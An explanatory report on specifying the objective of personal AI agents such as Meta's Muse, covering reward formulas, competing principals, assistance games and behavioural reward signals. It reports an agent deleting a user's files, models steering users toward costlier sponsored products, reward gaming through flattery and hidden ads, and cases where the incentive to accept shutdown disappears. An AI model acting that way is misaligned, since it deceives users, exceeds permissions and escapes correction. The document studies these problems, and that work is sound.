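# Specifying the objective of a personal AI assistant that acts online

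## What a personal assistant agent is and how it gets an objective

A personal assistant agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person, with access to that person's accounts and a computer. It is built on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent also has software that turns some of the model's output into actions, such as opening a web page, filling in a form, sending a message or paying a bill. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the example of an email from a colleague. A chatbot can help draft the reply, while an agent can in theory read the email, work out what the user might want to say, and send the reply itself.

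A user who hands over a task this way specifies the result but not the steps. Hundreds of rooms could satisfy "Book me a hotel for the conference", at different prices and under different cancellation terms. Whatever determines which one the agent picks is usually called its objective. The word refers to several things, and much of the confusion about these assistants comes from conflating them.

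### Muse and its competitors

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched an agent named Muse for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. According to Meta (2026), each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud that also holds the user's data. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that the machine has a browser the user can watch. People message Muse in its own app or in WhatsApp.

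Muse needs access to the user's accounts to be of much use. According to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, it connects to email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart-home apps, among others. The user chooses which apps to connect and what Muse may do in each, so Muse may be allowed to read mail but not send it. Axios adds that a permission can apply to a single task or transaction, or for a limited time. Passwords and card numbers are kept in a separate store, and Muse can use them without seeing them. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine and checks each action Muse tries to take on the internet, then allows it, blocks it, or asks the user.

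Muse also keeps a memory. In Meta's examples, Muse turns a recipe video the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu for a dinner party, and accounts for the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. A stored or inferred picture of the user's traits, preferences and goals is called a user model, and it lets an assistant act without a prompt. One sample message in Meta's publicity reads "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*).

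Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. It returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval, which Meta says it asks for before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Within weeks of the launch, users were posting about what Muse had done for them. *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (ABC News, 2026) mentions one user who said it had found and cancelled forgotten subscriptions, and another who said it had negotiated a lower internet bill.

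The approvals are a real check, but a narrower one than they may seem. Meta's executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may start approving by reflex, so Muse goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. An approval also covers only the option on the screen. A user who approves a flight hasn't seen the forty others that Muse passed over. Meta gives users a full audit trail of what Muse has done and plans to do, but a list of actions doesn't explain why Muse preferred one action to another. That preference comes from the model's training and instructions.

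Muse has several competitors. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched agents called dots on 29 September 2026, that each works in a browser on a separate computer in the cloud, and that plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* suggests that a dot could notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and start a refund request once the user approves. Google's Gemini Spark works in Gmail, Docs and Sheets while the user's phone is locked, either on a schedule or when a certain kind of email arrives, and should ask before it spends money or sends emails, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026). Unlike the others, OpenClaw has access to the user's own desktop, as Tom's Guide's *Google unveils Gemini Spark* points out. Axios reports that Summer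 Yue, who works at Meta, gave an OpenClaw agent access to her email, and the agent then deleted files on her Mac.

### From predicting text to earning reward

The assistant's model goes through several stages of training, each with a different definition of success, so no single line of code contains the whole objective.

Pretraining comes first. The model receives a stretch of existing text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_T$, training lowers the sum

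$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}).$$

Every term in that sum concerns text that already exists. During pretraining, no user sees the model's predictions, and they don't affect what the next token turns out to be. A prediction can't score better by helping, pleasing or misleading a user, so training gives no advantage to a model that tries to do so. In that sense, next-token prediction alone doesn't give the model a goal about the user. The model can still write as if it had goals, because its training text is full of people who want things. Depending on the opening lines, it can continue a dialogue as an honest travel agent or a dishonest one.

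Fine-tuning on human judgements trains the model towards answers that people consider good. People write good answers for the model to imitate, and other people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers commonly use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that predicts these judgements by giving each answer a score. They usually assume that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either answer. If A scores two points higher, the rater picks A about 88% of the time. The score serves as the reward, the number that the original model is trained to increase.

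The last stage is reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model attempts a task many times, a checker grades the results, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. The checker can be a simple program that confirms the answer to a maths problem, runs the tests on a piece of software, or looks for a confirmation number from a booking site. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes a reward for correctness with a penalty on thinking time, used for the first version of Muse Spark, the family of models behind Muse (no relation to Google's Gemini Spark). On some tests, including a mathematics competition, the model first improved by reasoning at greater length. The penalty then led it to compress its reasoning into far fewer tokens, after which it lengthened its reasoning again and improved further.

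Whether the score comes from a reward model or a checker, the standard formula for what training tries to maximise is the same:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

- $x$ is a situation: the user's request and whatever else the model can see. $D$ is the collection of situations that training draws on.
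- $y$ is what the model does in that situation.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, meaning the model seen as a rule that maps each situation to a probability for each possible action. $\theta$ stands for the parameters, which training adjusts.
- $r(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, here over situations and over the model's own actions.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, a frozen copy from before this stage.
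- $\mathrm{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting one. It is the average, over the trained model's actions, of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. It is zero when the two models agree and large when the trained model often does things that the starting model hardly ever did.
- $\beta$ is the price of moving away. Setting it to zero removes the penalty.

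The policy that maximises the formula makes each action's probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model picks a non-refundable rate in 1 of every 100 hotel bookings, and this choice gets one more point of reward than the alternative. With $\beta=1$, the best policy under the formula picks the non-refundable rate about 3 times in 100. With $\beta=0.2$ it does so 60 times in 100, and with $\beta=0.1$ more than 99 times. So the penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour, good or bad, and has no term for the user's interests. If the reward favours the wrong thing, a higher $\beta$ makes the model learn less of it, but also less of what the developer wanted it to learn.

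For an assistant that works over many steps, $y$ is a whole sequence of searches, page visits, messages and payments. In their survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the policy of a personalised agent as $\pi(a_t \mid s_t, h_t, p_u)$, the probability of taking action $a_t$ at step $t$. This probability depends on the state $s_t$ of the outside world, the agent's internal state $h_t$ (retrieved memories, reasoning so far) and a representation $p_u$ of what user $u$ prefers. The abstract aim, which leaves out the penalty term, is a policy with a high average $\mathcal{R}_u(\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the full course of the episode and $\mathcal{R}_u$ is feedback that reflects how well the episode suited that user.

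Their notation is useful because it separates two ways a user's behaviour can affect an assistant, both of which product pages tend to call "learning". The behaviour can change $p_u$, as when the assistant stores the fact that a user likes aisle seats and acts differently the next day with the same parameters. Or a developer can use the behaviour in the reward and train the model on it, which changes the parameters and may change what the model does for every other user.

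### What changes when reward depends on the user's next move

Suppose a developer builds the reward from a behavioural signal, something the user does after the assistant acts: she keeps an edit, complains, or returns the next day. There are good reasons to want this. A hired rater can't tell whether the hotel was quiet, and the guest can. The reward then has the form

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{b} P(b\mid x,y)\,s(b),$$

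where $b$ is a possible reaction, $P(b\mid x,y)$ is the probability that the user reacts that way after action $y$, and $s(b)$ is the score that the developer has attached to the reaction.

The objective now depends on how the user reacts. Because the score for each reaction is fixed, the model can increase its score only by making high-scoring reactions more likely, and every way of doing so counts equally. A better booking will make them more likely, but so may a booking that looks better than it is, one that is inconvenient to undo, or, over many sessions, a change in what the user expects from a hotel.

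Fine-tuning on raters' judgements can already reward a model for flattery, to a limited extent. But a rater is typically a stranger who judges single answers and has no further dealings with the model, while a user may deal with the same assistant every day, and it has access to her calendar and mail.

A model's objective can change even when the data stays the same. A model trained to predict the entries in a log of which bookings users kept will learn what sort of booking people keep, but its score doesn't improve if they keep more of them. If the same model is then rewarded each time a user keeps a booking, it learns to use what it knows about people's habits to get them to keep bookings.

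### Three meanings of "objective" in one booking

The intended objective is what the designers or the user want the assistant to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward is the number from the formula. The learned goal is what the trained model in fact steers towards, and it may match neither. ("Goal" is shorthand here. A model may have a bundle of habits that only resembles a goal over some range of cases.)

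In this invented example, what the user wants, what she asks for, what the developer rewards and what the model learns to favour all differ. A woman asks her assistant to book a room for a two-day conference, giving only the dates and the address. She also wants to be able to walk to the venue and to cancel if her talk falls through. The developer has set the reward at 1 if the booking still stands on the day of arrival and 0 otherwise. Most of the trips in training were to big cities, where well-known hotel chains have central branches and users were happy to keep the rooms, so the model learned to favour those chains.

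This town has three rooms to choose from. She would want the one in a small hotel beside the venue, which offers free cancellation. A non-refundable room across town has the highest expected reward, because people seldom cancel a room when they can't get their money back. For example, 98 in 100 such bookings might stand, against 90 in 100 for the small hotel, since talks do fall through. The assistant books the third room, at the chain hotel, which here is out by the airport, and she cancels after looking at the map. Pursuing the learned goal has therefore produced neither the room she wanted nor the reward.

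The two problems need different repairs. The non-refundable room came from a fault in the reward, so a model that followed this reward more closely would serve her worse. The airport hotel came from what the model learned, because the big-city trips did little to teach it the difference between "a well-known chain" and "a booking that stands". A better reward on the same trips might well not fix this. The developer would not have seen either problem in the training scores, which were high.

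### What the makers have disclosed

Little is public about how Muse's model was trained, and most of it concerns coding and reasoning. Besides describing the reward for correctness and its time penalty, Meta has said that more than 1,000 physicians helped curate health data for the first Muse Spark. *Meta Sparks A Price War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that training for version 1.1 emphasised managing context, operating computers and coordinating other agents. It lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed. Meta's announcement of version 1.2, quoted in Willison's *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), mentions much more computing power for training on coding tasks and a wider variety of training environments. Muse itself appears to run on version 1.3, since the links in Meta's *Introducing Muse* lead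 to that version. Meta released version 1.3 six days before Muse, and Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the improvements would help with personal agents.

Meta may also train its models on users' interactions with Muse. Meta says that people can opt out, and Axios reports that by default the company can use the queries people make to its models. Meta didn't say in its announcement how it would use the interactions. They could serve as text for a model to predict, examples for it to imitate, or realistic requests on which a checker grades it, or they could supply the reward. Only the last of these would make the user's reaction part of the reward, and the reward that Meta described in April has no term for it. Meta has also announced a version of Muse that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a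 key only the user holds, which would presumably prevent Meta from training on the conversations in it.

OpenAI's description is just as ambiguous. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of its launch page, describes dots as learning continuously from feedback and picking up a user's preferences and standards the longer the two work together. This could mean that a dot writes notes to its memory, with no change to its parameters, or that OpenAI retrains the model on the feedback. Meta's line about Muse "getting sharper along the way" has the same ambiguity, and Google's launch post for Gemini Spark covers features and permissions but doesn't describe training.

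So there's no basis here for saying whether Muse, dots or Gemini Spark earned reward in training when users kept a booking or came back the next day. To find out, an outside assessor would have to ask each maker which user actions count toward the reward, how much each one counts, and how long after the assistant acts they are counted.

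## Deciding whose interests the assistant serves and what counts as serving them

A full list of the user actions that count toward the reward doesn't specify what those actions are evidence of. If a man keeps the headphones his assistant ordered, the assistant may have followed his instruction, got him what he wanted, or left him better off. An assistant can do one of these without doing the others, so a designer can't judge whether a signal measures success well without first deciding which of them the assistant should aim for.

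*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) lists six things an AI system could be aligned to: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values. For a personal assistant, the choice is mostly among five targets: the literal instruction, the intention behind it, the preferences the user shows in behaviour, the preferences the user would endorse on reflection, and the user's wellbeing.

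### One late-night order, five targets

In an invented case, a man told his assistant in January that he wanted to keep his spending, apart from food and bills, under $400 a month. It is now the 20th of the month and he has spent $340. At a quarter to midnight he writes, "Order the grey headphones I was looking at." The page open in his browser lists them at $180. His mail contains a plane ticket for Friday and several statements for a credit card he isn't paying off. This year he has bought eleven things after ten at night and returned one of them, and no budget reminder has ever stopped him.

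| Target | What the assistant does | What it has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Literal instruction | Buys the grey pair from the open page for $180, with delivery on Monday | His words |
| Intention | Finds the same pair elsewhere for $165, with delivery on Thursday, and buys that | Why he wants them |
| Preferences shown in behaviour | Buys at once, leaves out the budget reminder, and offers the carrying case he usually adds | What he has done before |
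| Preferences on reflection | Reserves the $165 pair, points out that it would bring the month to $505, and asks whether to buy now or in the morning | What he would think with the facts in front of him |
| Wellbeing | Brings up the card debt, suggests $10 earplugs, and tries to talk him out of the headphones | What is good for him |

Under three of the five targets, the assistant orders the headphones before midnight. Only the last two, his reflective preferences and his wellbeing, take his budget into account, and they can conflict. After thinking it over, he might well decide that a night's sleep on the plane is worth going $105 over budget. An assistant that served his reflective preferences would then place the order, while one that served his wellbeing might keep discouraging him, depending on the theory of wellbeing it used. If noise is also ruining his sleep at home, better headphones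 could do a lot for his health.

The behavioural target seems the most factual of the five, but his behaviour includes two conflicting choices, because he also set the budget in January. Revealed preference (the idea that people's choices show what they want) gives no rule for ranking a considered choice above an impulsive one. Korinek and Balwit point out that people juggle several values whose balance shifts over time, and that the resulting behaviour may fit no utility function (a rule that gives each outcome a single number, with the person always picking the highest).

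Following the literal instruction has the opposite weakness. It requires almost no guesswork, which makes the assistant predictable, but people leave most of what they want unsaid. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". Each objective further down the table requires the assistant to infer more about the man, and each inference can be wrong or can be influenced by someone else's interests without his noticing.

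### The other parties to the order

Several parties besides the user have a stake in the purchase of these headphones. The assistant's maker may earn a commission, and a brand may have paid to appear first. A shop is selling the headphones, and the user may have a wife who shares the bank account.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024), a Google DeepMind study, describes alignment as a relationship among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. On this account, an assistant is misaligned when it unduly favours one party at another's expense, and the study lists six ways this can happen. The assistant can pursue its own goals at the expense of the user or of society. The developer can also gain at the expense of either. The user can gain at society's expense, as when an assistant helps with a fraud. Society can gain at the user's expense,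 as it would if an assistant refused, because of the emissions, to book a flight the user needed. Advertisers are not a separate party in this account, because they act through the developer, who decides whether to sell them influence.

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, even if this harms others. A socially aligned system takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and changes nothing. Because the model does what Mark wants, this is a failure of social alignment rather than direct alignment.

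The distinction is useful for the effects on third parties, but it needs care with a personal assistant. Korinek and Balwit use "operator" for whoever creates, operates and controls the system, and they acknowledge in a footnote that these may be different entities. They are different for an assistant like Muse, which Meta builds and runs but which does errands for the user. An assistant that steers its user towards shops that pay commission has perfect direct alignment if the company is the operator, but has failed if the user is. A designer therefore has to name the principals, the parties whose instructions or interests the assistant should serve, and say which of them takes priority when they conflict.

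An assistant that is loyal to its user can still treat other people badly. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A man has accidentally promised the same evening to his wife, for their twentieth anniversary, and to a visiting secretary-general. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. Russell's remedy is to have the assistant weigh the consequences for everyone. Aguirre and colleagues reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect the user's own values and manners, and most users wouldn't delay a plane to keep a dinner date. They would also let users set how much weight the assistant gives to other people's interests, above a required minimum.

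That answer works for decent users. But Aguirre and colleagues concede that an assistant that copies a user's regard for other people will also copy the user's disregard for them, and they leave such cases to new laws and norms. The required minimum therefore has to protect other people when loyalty to the user would not, and someone other than the user has to set it.

### Loyalty as a design rule and as a legal duty

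Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to put a client's interests ahead of their own. Aguirre and colleagues proposed a similar standard for software. They define an AI system as loyal to the degree that its design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones visible, and puts the user's interests first. Under their criteria, which are concrete enough to check, designers should remove features that financially benefit the system's creators or funders through its recommendations or automated actions. Users should see a prominent notice of any conflict that remains. Users or auditors should also be able to inspect the system's goals and preferably adjust its trade-offs, such as the one between price and privacy.

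Aguirre and colleagues doubt that disclosing the conflicts and letting people decide would be enough. They expect companies to bury the disclosures in terms of use that nobody reads. If the law forbids that, they expect notices to become so common that people dismiss them unread, as they do with European privacy pop-ups.

Two parts of the proposal are weaker. The first is the suggestion that an AI could be more loyal than a human professional because it has no salary or pride of its own. Its maker still has revenue, which can influence the assistant through its training, its instructions and the choice of shops it can reach. The second is the account of what the assistant should aim for. Aguirre and colleagues write that the user's wellbeing could be "absolutely paramount", and a page later that the system should ideally derive its values from revealed preferences. For the man with the headphones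 those are different instructions, so requiring the assistant to be loyal to him doesn't settle what serving him means.

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) returned to the subject in August 2026 with a policy brief, *Designing Loyalty*. The brief proposes treating both the developer that trains the model and the deployer that turns it into a product as fiduciaries, especially in higher-stakes areas such as finance and health care. It notes that no rule or standard mechanism currently makes these companies disclose their conflicts of interest. It also describes agents that compare prices with what they have learned of a user's preferences and willingness to pay. That information helps an assistant find a good deal, but it would help a seller just as much to find the highest price the user will accept.

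The advantage of a legal duty over a design rule is that a user can sue over a breach. But a court would need to distinguish a disloyal recommendation from a merely poor one, and a single purchase seldom provides enough evidence to do so. Detecting a bias towards sponsors requires records of many comparable purchases, which the company holds.

### What happens when the operator has something to sell

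Researchers have begun to measure how much an operator's commercial interest can distort an assistant's advice and whether users notice. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inserted personalised product advertisements into its answers and tested it on 179 people. Participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and rated answers with unlabelled advertising more highly, but when they learned what the chatbot had been doing, they called it manipulative and intrusive. A reward based only on the ratings would have favoured the hidden advertisements.

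In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had about 2,000 people pick an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a conversational assistant. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When the search page merely placed sponsored books prominently, people chose one 22% of the time, hardly more than chance. When the assistant tried to persuade them, they chose one 61% of the time. Most didn't notice any steering, and adding a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference, which supports the doubts of Aguirre and colleagues about disclosure. But a free e-book is a low-stakes choice, and people may resist more when spending their own money.

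In those experiments, the operator had told the assistant to persuade. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks at what models do when the operator's interest and the user's simply conflict, for instance when a sponsored product costs more but is no better. Most of the models tested put the company first in many of these situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product at almost twice the price 83% of the time. GPT-5.1 brought up sponsored alternatives in 94% of cases where the user was already trying to buy something else. The rates also varied with how rich the user seemed.

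These results come from older models in constructed situations and don't show how any company runs its products. They do show that a line or two of operator instructions was enough to make the models steer users, without any retraining, and that users usually couldn't tell. Competition can discourage restrictions, because users run into them, but it can't do much about steering that users don't see. This weakens a common argument for leaving such matters to the market. An earlier version of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, for example, justified giving developers broad latitude by trusting that those who restrict users too much will be "less competitive in an open market".

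### What three developers have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a document on how their models should behave. These documents state the intended objective, but they differ in what they put first. The section on testing covers whether training makes the models behave as described.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source in a "chain of command": OpenAI's fixed rules come first, then the application's developer, then the user. It also sets defaults that the developer or user can change. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company reorganised the document on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes agency as strengthening people's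 ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected.

The new text comes close to choosing among the five targets. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects both a model that follows instructions "only literally, or optimizes for immediate approval" and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how the user might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had time to think, and it may raise these points. But it must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. In the headphones example, the assistant would mention the $505 and then do what the user says.

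OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the company intends to optimise responses for "user benefit and not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". Someone has to judge which time is "non-beneficial", and that would probably be OpenAI, which profits from the time users spend. OpenAI also promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise a model's objectivity. That promise covers its own products, such as ChatGPT, but not an assistant that a shop builds on an OpenAI model.

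OpenAI states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue on their own. It protects the interests of third parties and society mainly through fixed limits, because if models decided which instructions were good for society, OpenAI would in effect be ruling on morality for everyone. Mowshowitz notes that the October revision moved the principle on controlling side effects from a level nobody can override to one that users can, which makes this protection easier to switch off, at least on paper.

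Anthropic published the constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action. Anthropic includes the user's wellbeing in what it means by helpfulness. Claude should attend to a user's immediate desires, deeper goals and unstated standards, respect their right to decide matters within their own life, and give weight to their long-term flourishing. It should be engaging only in the way that "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing" is, so that people return because they benefit and not out of compulsion. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

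The constitution names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build on Claude) and users. An operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against their basic interests. This is closer to a loyalty rule than a plain ranking of principals would be, although in retail it is hard to distinguish restricting a user from working against them. For example, a retailer's assistant restricts the user if it mentions only the retailer's own headphones, but works against him if it falsely tells him that no cheaper pair exists. Claude should be honest and considerate with people on the other side of a negotiation, but they aren't principals, so it should not represent their interests.

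Microsoft's Humanist AI Code of Conduct is still a 37-page draft. Revell reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) that it focuses on human control and should guide model development in 2027 and beyond. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. A model must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. "Autonomy" here means the model's freedom to act alone, whereas in the other two documents the autonomy that matters is the user's.

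Control of this kind protects the man from an assistant that defies him. It protects him less from one that shows him only the pairs that pay commission and then obeys him at midnight, because that assistant could pass every test of obedience and still leave him worse off.

### Why uncertainty gives an assistant a reason to ask

All this talk of raising considerations and checking with the user has a mathematical counterpart. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model assistance as a game between a person and a machine who share one reward function that only the person knows. Researchers now call it an assistance game. At each step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$, the person takes an action $a^H_t$, the machine takes an action $a^R_t$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on all three. Both players try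 to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards, and $\theta$ stands for what the person cares about. The person knows $\theta$. The machine starts with a probability for each value that $\theta$ might take, and it revises those probabilities as it watches what the person does.

Unlike in ordinary training on a reward, the machine's objective here is the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, and the person's behaviour is evidence about it. Getting the person to show more approval therefore doesn't in itself advance the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the machine's best policy depends only on the current state and its current beliefs about $\theta$, and that the person often does best by teaching, which means choosing informative actions even when he would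 act differently on his own.

The reason to ask comes out most clearly in a smaller model by the same group, *The Off-Switch Game*. Let $U$ be the value to the person of some action, which the machine doesn't know. It can act, which is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$ on average. It can do nothing, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the person decide. A person who knows his own mind says yes only when $U$ is positive, so proposing is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$. The gain from asking is

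$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]-\max(\mathbb{E}[U],0),$$

which is never negative.

Suppose the assistant gives a 70% chance that the headphones are worth $40 more to the man than their price and a 30% chance that they are worth $60 less. Buying without asking is worth $0.7\times 40-0.3\times 60=10$ dollars on average. Asking first is worth $0.7\times 40=28$ dollars, because he would turn down the bad purchase. Asking therefore gains him $18 on average, and the assistant should ask if he would pay less than that to avoid the interruption.

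The argument can fail in several ways, all of them likely in a real product.

- **The assistant is certain.** If it gives 100% to the $40 case, acting and asking are both worth 40 and the gain is zero. This holds whether or not the certainty is justified. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed cases in which errors in the reward function that programmers supply remove the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command.
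- **The person answers badly.** If he gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, asking is worth $28-46e$, which falls below the value of simply buying once $e$ passes about 0.39. If he approves everything at midnight, asking is worth exactly as much as buying, and the question is a formality.
- **Somebody else's reward is in the formula.** Add a commission that counts for $m$ whenever the sale goes through. Buying is now worth $10+m$ and asking $28+0.7m$, since he refuses three times in ten. At $m=30$ the gain from asking has halved to 9. Above $m=60$ the assistant does better by not asking at all.

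The commission case matters most for an assistant with a sponsor. The assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants protects the user only if the user's reward is the assistant's whole objective. Including the operator's commission in that objective distorts the recommendation and lowers the value of consulting the user.

Interruptions also burden the user. *Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring personal agents by $U-\lambda P$, where $U$ here is the net value delivered, $P$ is the burden of supervision on the user, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that burden. The formula rightly penalises an assistant that pesters people. But the value delivered may include how useful the user perceives the agent to be, and Tang and colleagues found that people rated covert advertising highly. An assistant that steers its user smoothly and never asks could therefore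 score very well. One of the paper's examples is a better guide. If a purchase would push a user's investments past a limit the user has chosen, the agent should pause the order and ask, even though the original instruction was to buy.

An assistance game also assumes there is one $\theta$ to learn. The man seems to have one $\theta$ at midnight and another in January. The designer must decide which version of him the machine should learn from, which is the same choice as the one among the five targets.

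### Paternalism and exploitation

Critics of wellbeing targets call them paternalistic. They argue that adults should decide how to spend their own money, and that an assistant learns very little from a user's mail and receipts about what makes that person's life go well. A single company's idea of wellbeing would also affect millions of people at once. Wellbeing targets are easy to abuse, since a bank's assistant could recommend the bank's own savings account and claim it was for the customer's good.

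Defenders can reply that he set the budget himself, so an assistant that reminds him of it is carrying out his instruction, much like a friend who hides someone's cigarettes at their request. They can add that the assistant has no neutral option, because it must show some pair of headphones first and either mention the month's total or leave it out, and each choice affects what he does. This reply is strong when the user has stated a goal. Without one, it justifies much less, perhaps a mention of the card debt but hardly a refusal.

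The objection to behavioural targets is that they encourage an assistant to exploit its users. People's behaviour includes their lapses in judgement, so an assistant rewarded for completed purchases has an incentive to make suggestions late at night, when those lapses are more likely. Sellers can also induce the behaviour, as the e-book experiment showed, and the resulting purchases are then recorded as the user's preferences.

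One argument for judging people's interests by their behaviour is that what they say they want is often only what they would like to be true of themselves. Many people announce budgets they don't much care about, and a man who buys headphones whenever he can may just like headphones. Behaviour also doesn't depend on anyone's theory of the good life. But some behaviour is better evidence than the rest. Keeping a purchase for a month after seeing the total, with an easy way to return it, is decent evidence of what the man wants, while tapping "approve" in bed is poor evidence. To tell them apart, a designer has to apply the reflective standard and ask which choices he would stand by.

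The arguments are easier to satisfy together if the targets have different roles. The assistant can aim for what he would endorse on reflection and treat his behaviour as evidence of it. His instructions limit what the assistant may do without asking. A worry about his wellbeing is a reason to speak up once, but it doesn't permit the assistant to overrule him. The objective should exclude the operator's revenue, because the user can't see or correct for its influence. Under this arrangement, the assistant finds the $165 pair, tells him how his spending stands this month and offers to wait until morning. If he replies "yes, tonight", it buys them.

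## Turning what users do into a reward

A developer who treats behaviour as evidence of what users would endorse must choose which behaviour to record and how to convert it into a number. The most detailed public accounts of this cover chatbots and coding tools, which have had large numbers of users for longer than shopping and booking agents have. The problems are similar for both groups, since a programmer who keeps or deletes an agent's code is in much the same position as a traveller who keeps or cancels an agent's booking.

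### Five signals compared

Companies and researchers have used or proposed five main kinds of behavioural signal.

| Signal | How often it arrives | Delay | What affects it besides quality | Cheap ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction, such as a heart or thumbs up | Rarely | Seconds | Mood, and which users like tapping icons | Warmth, flattery, farewells |
| Accepted or kept edit | Very often | Seconds to accept, hours or days to keep | Whether the user checked the work | Short, safe suggestions; padding |
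| Complaint in the next message | Often | Usually one turn | Changes of mind, tastes peculiar to one user | Avoiding hard tasks, hiding faults |
| Task completion | Whenever a checker exists | End of the task | Gaps in what the checker tests | Passing the check by another route |
| Return visit | At most once per user per day | A day to several weeks | Habit, need, lack of an alternative | Dependence, unfinished business |

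Some kinds of user feedback are far more frequent than others. Users give a heart to about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's AI chatbot, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). In contrast, users accept or reject every suggestion shown by Tab, a feature of the code editor Cursor that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain).

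In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5% of the messages, the user retried an earlier request and gave feedback. Only 1.25% expressed praise, so a developer who trains on users' replies will learn mostly from what went wrong.

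Return visits take the longest to observe and are the hardest to trace to a particular action. *SAGE* (2026), a system that rewrites a deployed chatbot's instructions, compares versions by whether users come back the next day, and each comparison takes about 48 hours. That works for choosing among two to four sets of instructions, but it would be a poor way to teach a model which of the previous day's messages brought a user back.

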